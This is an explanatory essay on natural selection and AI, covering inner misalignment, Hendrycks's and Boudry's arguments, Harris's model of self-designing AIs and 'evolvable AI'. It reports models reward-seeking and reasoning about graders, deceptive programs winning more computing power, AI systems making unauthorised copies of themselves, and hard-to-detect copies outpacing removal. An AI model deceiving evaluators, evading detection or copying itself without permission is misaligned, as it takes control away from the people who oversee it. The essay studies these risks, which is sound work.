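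Biologists face a version of the same problem. Selecting foxes for tameness changed their ears because of how foxes develop, and Belyaev could not have used a formula for selection to predict floppy ears rather than longer legs. In a language model, the network's design and earlier training similarly determine which other traits change. Breeders and AI developers can learn from experience which traits tend to change together, but that knowledge may not transfer from one species or model to the next.

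### Evidence about inner misalignment

The coin and hint experiments support the weak conclusion from the human case that training does not guarantee the intended goal. In both, developers rewarded one thing and got a system that pursued or followed another. But neither system needed to be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense to behave this way. A small model that copies the suggested letter may have a habit rather than a goal, and it has no plans that could become more dangerous as its abilities improve.

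The o3 result is more worrying because the model reasoned about its grader and adjusted its behaviour to suit. It also matches the human case poorly, because a reward-seeking model aims at something very close to what training selects for, while most people don't aim to spread their genes. The nearest human equivalent to such a model is the unusual sperm donor who wants as many genetic children as possible.

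This may happen more readily in models than in people because a model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. So we may be able to infer from the human case that developers will not automatically get the goal they intended, but not what they will get instead. The o3 checkpoints seem to have moved towards a single, flexible aim, whereas someone who reasoned only from evolution would expect a collection of separate tastes, like those for sugar and sex.

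Whether reward-seeking counts as inner misalignment depends on how the training objective is defined. If the objective is the reward itself, a model that seeks reward has learned the objective, and the fault lies in what the developers chose to reward. If the objective is the behaviour the developers intended, the model has learned a proxy for it. The practical danger is similar in both cases, because such a model has no reason to behave well when no grader appears to be present.

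A more serious ambiguity is why the model wants approval. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The second kind would be deceptively aligned, like the agent that visited corner A only until its training was over. Their method does not distinguish between the two, so the rise in reward-seeking alone is not evidence that o3 was hiding a goal of its own.

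The same method could, however, help interpret the experiments on good traits. A model might be truthful on a test because it values truthfulness or because it expects a grader to reward truthful answers. Researchers could train one copy to believe that graders reward truthful answers and another to believe that they reward flattering ones. If both copies remained equally truthful, the trait would not depend on what the model believes graders reward. If the second copy began to flatter, the original training would have taught the model mainly what to expect from its graders.

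## Do AI systems themselves undergo natural selection?

Selection can act on AI models as well as on the possible outputs of one model. Companies run many copies of some models, build successors to some and abandon others. If these choices amount to natural selection, they could change what AI systems are like over many generations, even if no single training run goes wrong.

### Do AI models meet Lewontin's conditions?

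Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are that individuals differ, that they reproduce at different rates, and that fitness is passed from parents to offspring. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) accepts that AI models already meet these conditions. Models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another. They form lineages, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and market competition determines which models survive.

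Heredity is less tidy than in wolves, because a new model can inherit several different things:

| What a new model can inherit | How it gets there |
|---|---|
| Weights | Developers copy an older model's weights and train them further |
| Code | Engineers reuse software for training and running models |
| Training data | Developers reuse old collections, and new ones include text that older models wrote |
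| Design recipe | Engineers keep the choices of architecture, reward and training schedule that worked |

A large new model usually starts with random weights, so it can belong to a lineage without inheriting its predecessor's weights. Inheritance can also cross between lineages. Dalla Riva (2026) points out in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that text written by today's models enters the training data of later ones, which may belong to rival companies.

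For an AI system, reproduction could mean running another copy or building a new version. If demand for a chatbot doubles, its owner may run twice as many copies of the same weights. Heredity is perfect in these copies, but there is no variation among them. New versions do vary, but there are far fewer of them than copies.

It is also hard to tell whether a model's fitness is heritable. A popular model often has a popular successor, partly because the first model's revenue helped pay for the second. If a different design would have done equally well with the same money and customers, the successor's popularity came from the company rather than from anything inherited from the earlier model. Dalla Riva is similarly cautious and derives results about competition between model lineages only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

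So the conditions hold, though loosely. At present, people decide which models get copied, including developers, managers, customers and regulators.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will produce selfish AI systems. To keep up with their competitors, companies and armed forces adopt the most effective AI they can get and let it make more of the decisions. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Hendrycks predicts that the winning systems "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

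"Selfish" has a technical meaning here, as it does when Dawkins applies it to genes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI acts selfishly if it helps people develop a more intelligent but harder-to-interpret model, because people lose some of their control, even if the AI was only doing what they asked.

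Systems that people find hard to switch off will stay on, whatever the cause, so selection can favor them even if they have no goals and do no reasoning. Soares and others make a different argument, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down. Their argument applies only to systems that have goals and reason about them. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls it strange that the debate about AI risk pays so little attention to selection, which is known to produce selfish creatures.

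### The comparison with dogs

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, nevertheless reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They accept that AI systems undergo natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but on Godfrey-Smith's account a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. They think the most important is whether selection is blind or guided by someone with a result in mind.

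Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decide which dogs breed, and they have usually kept dogs that attack people from breeding. As a result, most dogs are friendly. Breeders who wanted dogs aggressive towards other animals got those too, so the outcome depends on what breeders want.

Biologists judge domestication by whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since many roam freely and choose their own mates. AI models are more clearly domesticated. As Boudry points out, GPT-4 did not compete with other models in the wild and then produce GPT-5. Developers also mostly want models to be cooperative and harmless, and they hurry to correct a chatbot that, for example, encourages suicide.

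Hendrycks expects competition to override such wishes. Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition between companies need not make their products dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety above all. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Similarly, rival governments may want killer robots, but they don't want those robots to kill their makers.

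The airline comparison works only for dangers that customers or regulators can see. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks would find nothing 99% of the time, but the same model would fail about once a day if it handled a million tasks a day.

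Developers also select for different traits than farmers do, according to a figure from the same team on the website of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Animal breeders have selected for traits that do not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm. Developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI escape their control.

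Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Dogs far outnumber wolves, largely because people like having them around. An AI that is pleasant, obedient and hard to do without could also spread very widely, and people could gradually lose influence to it even if it was never aggressive. The comparison with dogs is therefore a good reply to the prediction that competition will make AI aggressive, but a weaker one to the prediction that AI will gain influence at people's expense.

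Boudry and Friederich say their reply would no longer apply if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. In their joint paper, *The Selfish Machine*, they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would then be a grave danger. Boudry illustrates this with Robotic Park, an imaginary military project from Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm*. Millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves, so selection favours traits that help robots win fights.

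### AI systems that design their successors

Dog breeders decide which dogs mate but don't design the puppies, whereas with AI, people have both designed the new versions and decided which to keep. AI is now taking over part of the design work. Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*, June 2026). The company also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for (Open Magazine, *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns*).

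*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection would act on AI programs that propose their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program gets, and that amount is the program's fitness.

Mutations in DNA are usually small, and later mutations can reverse them, so biologists can model evolution as a random walk among similar genomes. An AI might instead redesign its successor completely. A terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10^2,400,000,000,000 programs, so a lineage would almost never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the random walk with an infinite tree of possible designs, on which lineages only move forwards. In this model, each program has a fixed probability of proposing each of its possible successors.

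A program's long-run success then depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies each generation. This average is a geometric mean, so for two generations it is the square root of the product of the two factors.

Suppose programs P and Q start with one unit of computing power each. P has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Q has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

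| Generation | Size of P's line | Size of Q's line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

A program's ability to design good successors eventually outweighs its own performance. P was three times as fit as Q, but Q's line takes over because its lineage exponent is 2, while P's is 1. By the tenth generation, Q's line has more than 99% of the computing power.

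### Why fitness need not rise

The model does not guarantee that successors will be good. Suppose a program has a fitness of 1, and each program in its line can design only one successor, which is 10% less fit than its designer. Mean fitness then falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and approaches zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there is only one design at any time. In the Price equation, the selection part is zero and the transmission part accounts for the whole fall.

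Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself. But a rule against ever doing so could block progress, because a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards something better.

Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called locking. Locking requires each program to have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies.

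Suppose 10% of each unlocked program's successors in the declining line are locked copies, while the other 90% follow the next, worse design. Mean fitness still falls at first, to about 0.75 after five generations. But locked copies of the original program keep their fitness of 1 while the other programs decline in number. After 20 generations, these copies make up about 88% of the population, and mean fitness has risen to almost 0.99.

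A weaker condition is that each program has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If that minimum is 10%, the condition guarantees only that long-run average fitness will not stay below a tenth of the maximum.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

High fitness benefits people only if they give computing power to the right programs. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. The two parts vary independently, and a program's deceptiveness has no effect on how capable its successors are. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population approaches the maximum of both parts.

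Suppose capability raises fitness from 1 to 2, and deception adds 0.2. Four kinds of program start with equal shares, and each produces only exact copies of itself:

| Kind of program | Fitness | Share after 10 generations | Share after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Capable, honest | 2.0 | 28% | 1% |
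| Capable, deceptive | 2.2 | 72% | 99% |

Deception spreads because it gives programs that are already capable a small extra advantage. It does not replace capability, since honest, capable programs easily beat less capable deceptive ones.

The result would change if evaluators dropped every program they caught deceiving them. A capable deceiver's expected fitness would then exceed 2.0 only if its chance of being caught were below about 9% per generation. Breeders made dogs less aggressive in roughly this way, but aggression is easier to see than deception. Strict checks would also favour the deceivers that are hardest to catch.

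Harris suggests allocating computing power according to automatic tests rather than human judgment. This would remove one pressure towards deception, because programs would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, and people would still have to choose tests that measure what they want. Even a population with nearly the highest possible fitness could be dangerous if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

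The model leaves out communication, cooperation, responses to what people do, and the merging of code between programs. A program's fitness also never depends on its rivals. In a real market, an exact copy of the best chatbot from 2023 would attract few users in 2026, so a locked design could still become less successful. Harris's results are best understood as showing what could happen under the stated assumptions, not as a forecast of how AI will develop.

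### Evolvable AI as a major transition

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry wrote in *PNAS* in April 2026 about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest in the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that such systems could bring about a new major transition in evolution.

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. They added that after a transition, things that could once replicate independently can replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, complex cells probably arose when a bacterium joined a host cell of another kind. Critics objected that the original list of eight transitions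 lacked unity, since the emergence of human societies with language did not involve such a merger.

Evolvable AI would be a new way of storing and transmitting inherited information, but it would not necessarily involve people merging with AI. The biologist Paul Rainey has considered whether people and AI could together become a new kind of individual. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that the combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation so that selection could act on them as wholes. People who use chatbots do not meet that standard, since their children do not inherit the chatbot as part of themselves. The dangers of evolvable AI are the same whether or not it counts as a major transition, which depends partly on how that term is defined.

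Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Developers already use repeated variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts these methods as domesticated because people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

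AI systems in the ecosystem scenario could evolve faster than most animals. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from other bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. According to an article in Stuff, Müller and colleagues think a language model could go further by predicting what it needs to survive and replicate, then finding and adding the code.

### How close is uncontrolled copying?

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argued in a *PNAS* commentary that Müller and colleagues overstated how close it is. They replied in July 2026 that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities but think the abilities could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

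In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models might be able to spread between poorly protected devices without human help within months. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a replicator would be hard to shut down.

These developments weaken Boudry's case about timing, but they do not show that uncontrolled evolution has begun. Müller and colleagues also appeal to an "intuition" they share with Hendrycks that regulators should act at once. A few experts' intuition is weak evidence about timing. Their better argument is the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This argument doesn't require them to be right about the timing, although people can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

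They propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. They recommend assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

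### What depends on human control

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions today, but mostly through people's decisions. If human control over copying lapsed, the conditions could still hold, with different causes:

| Condition | Today | If AI systems copied themselves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Developers design new versions, with growing help from AI | Copies would need to change their own code, instructions or weights |
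| Heredity | Developers reuse weights, code, data and recipes | Each copy would carry its parent's weights and code |
| Unequal copying | People choose which models to run and develop | Copies would differ in how well they found computers and avoided removal |

Natural selection could improve a self-copying AI system only if some copies differed. Computers can copy files almost perfectly, so such a system could spread widely without evolving.

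Suppose defenders remove 90% of ordinary copies each round but only 50% of a variant that is harder to detect, and five new copies then replace each survivor. The number of ordinary copies halves each round, while the variant multiplies by 2.5. If there are 1,000 ordinary copies and one variant at the start, there will be about 31 ordinary copies and 98 of the variant after five rounds. To reduce the variant's numbers, the defenders would have to remove more than 80% of its copies each round.
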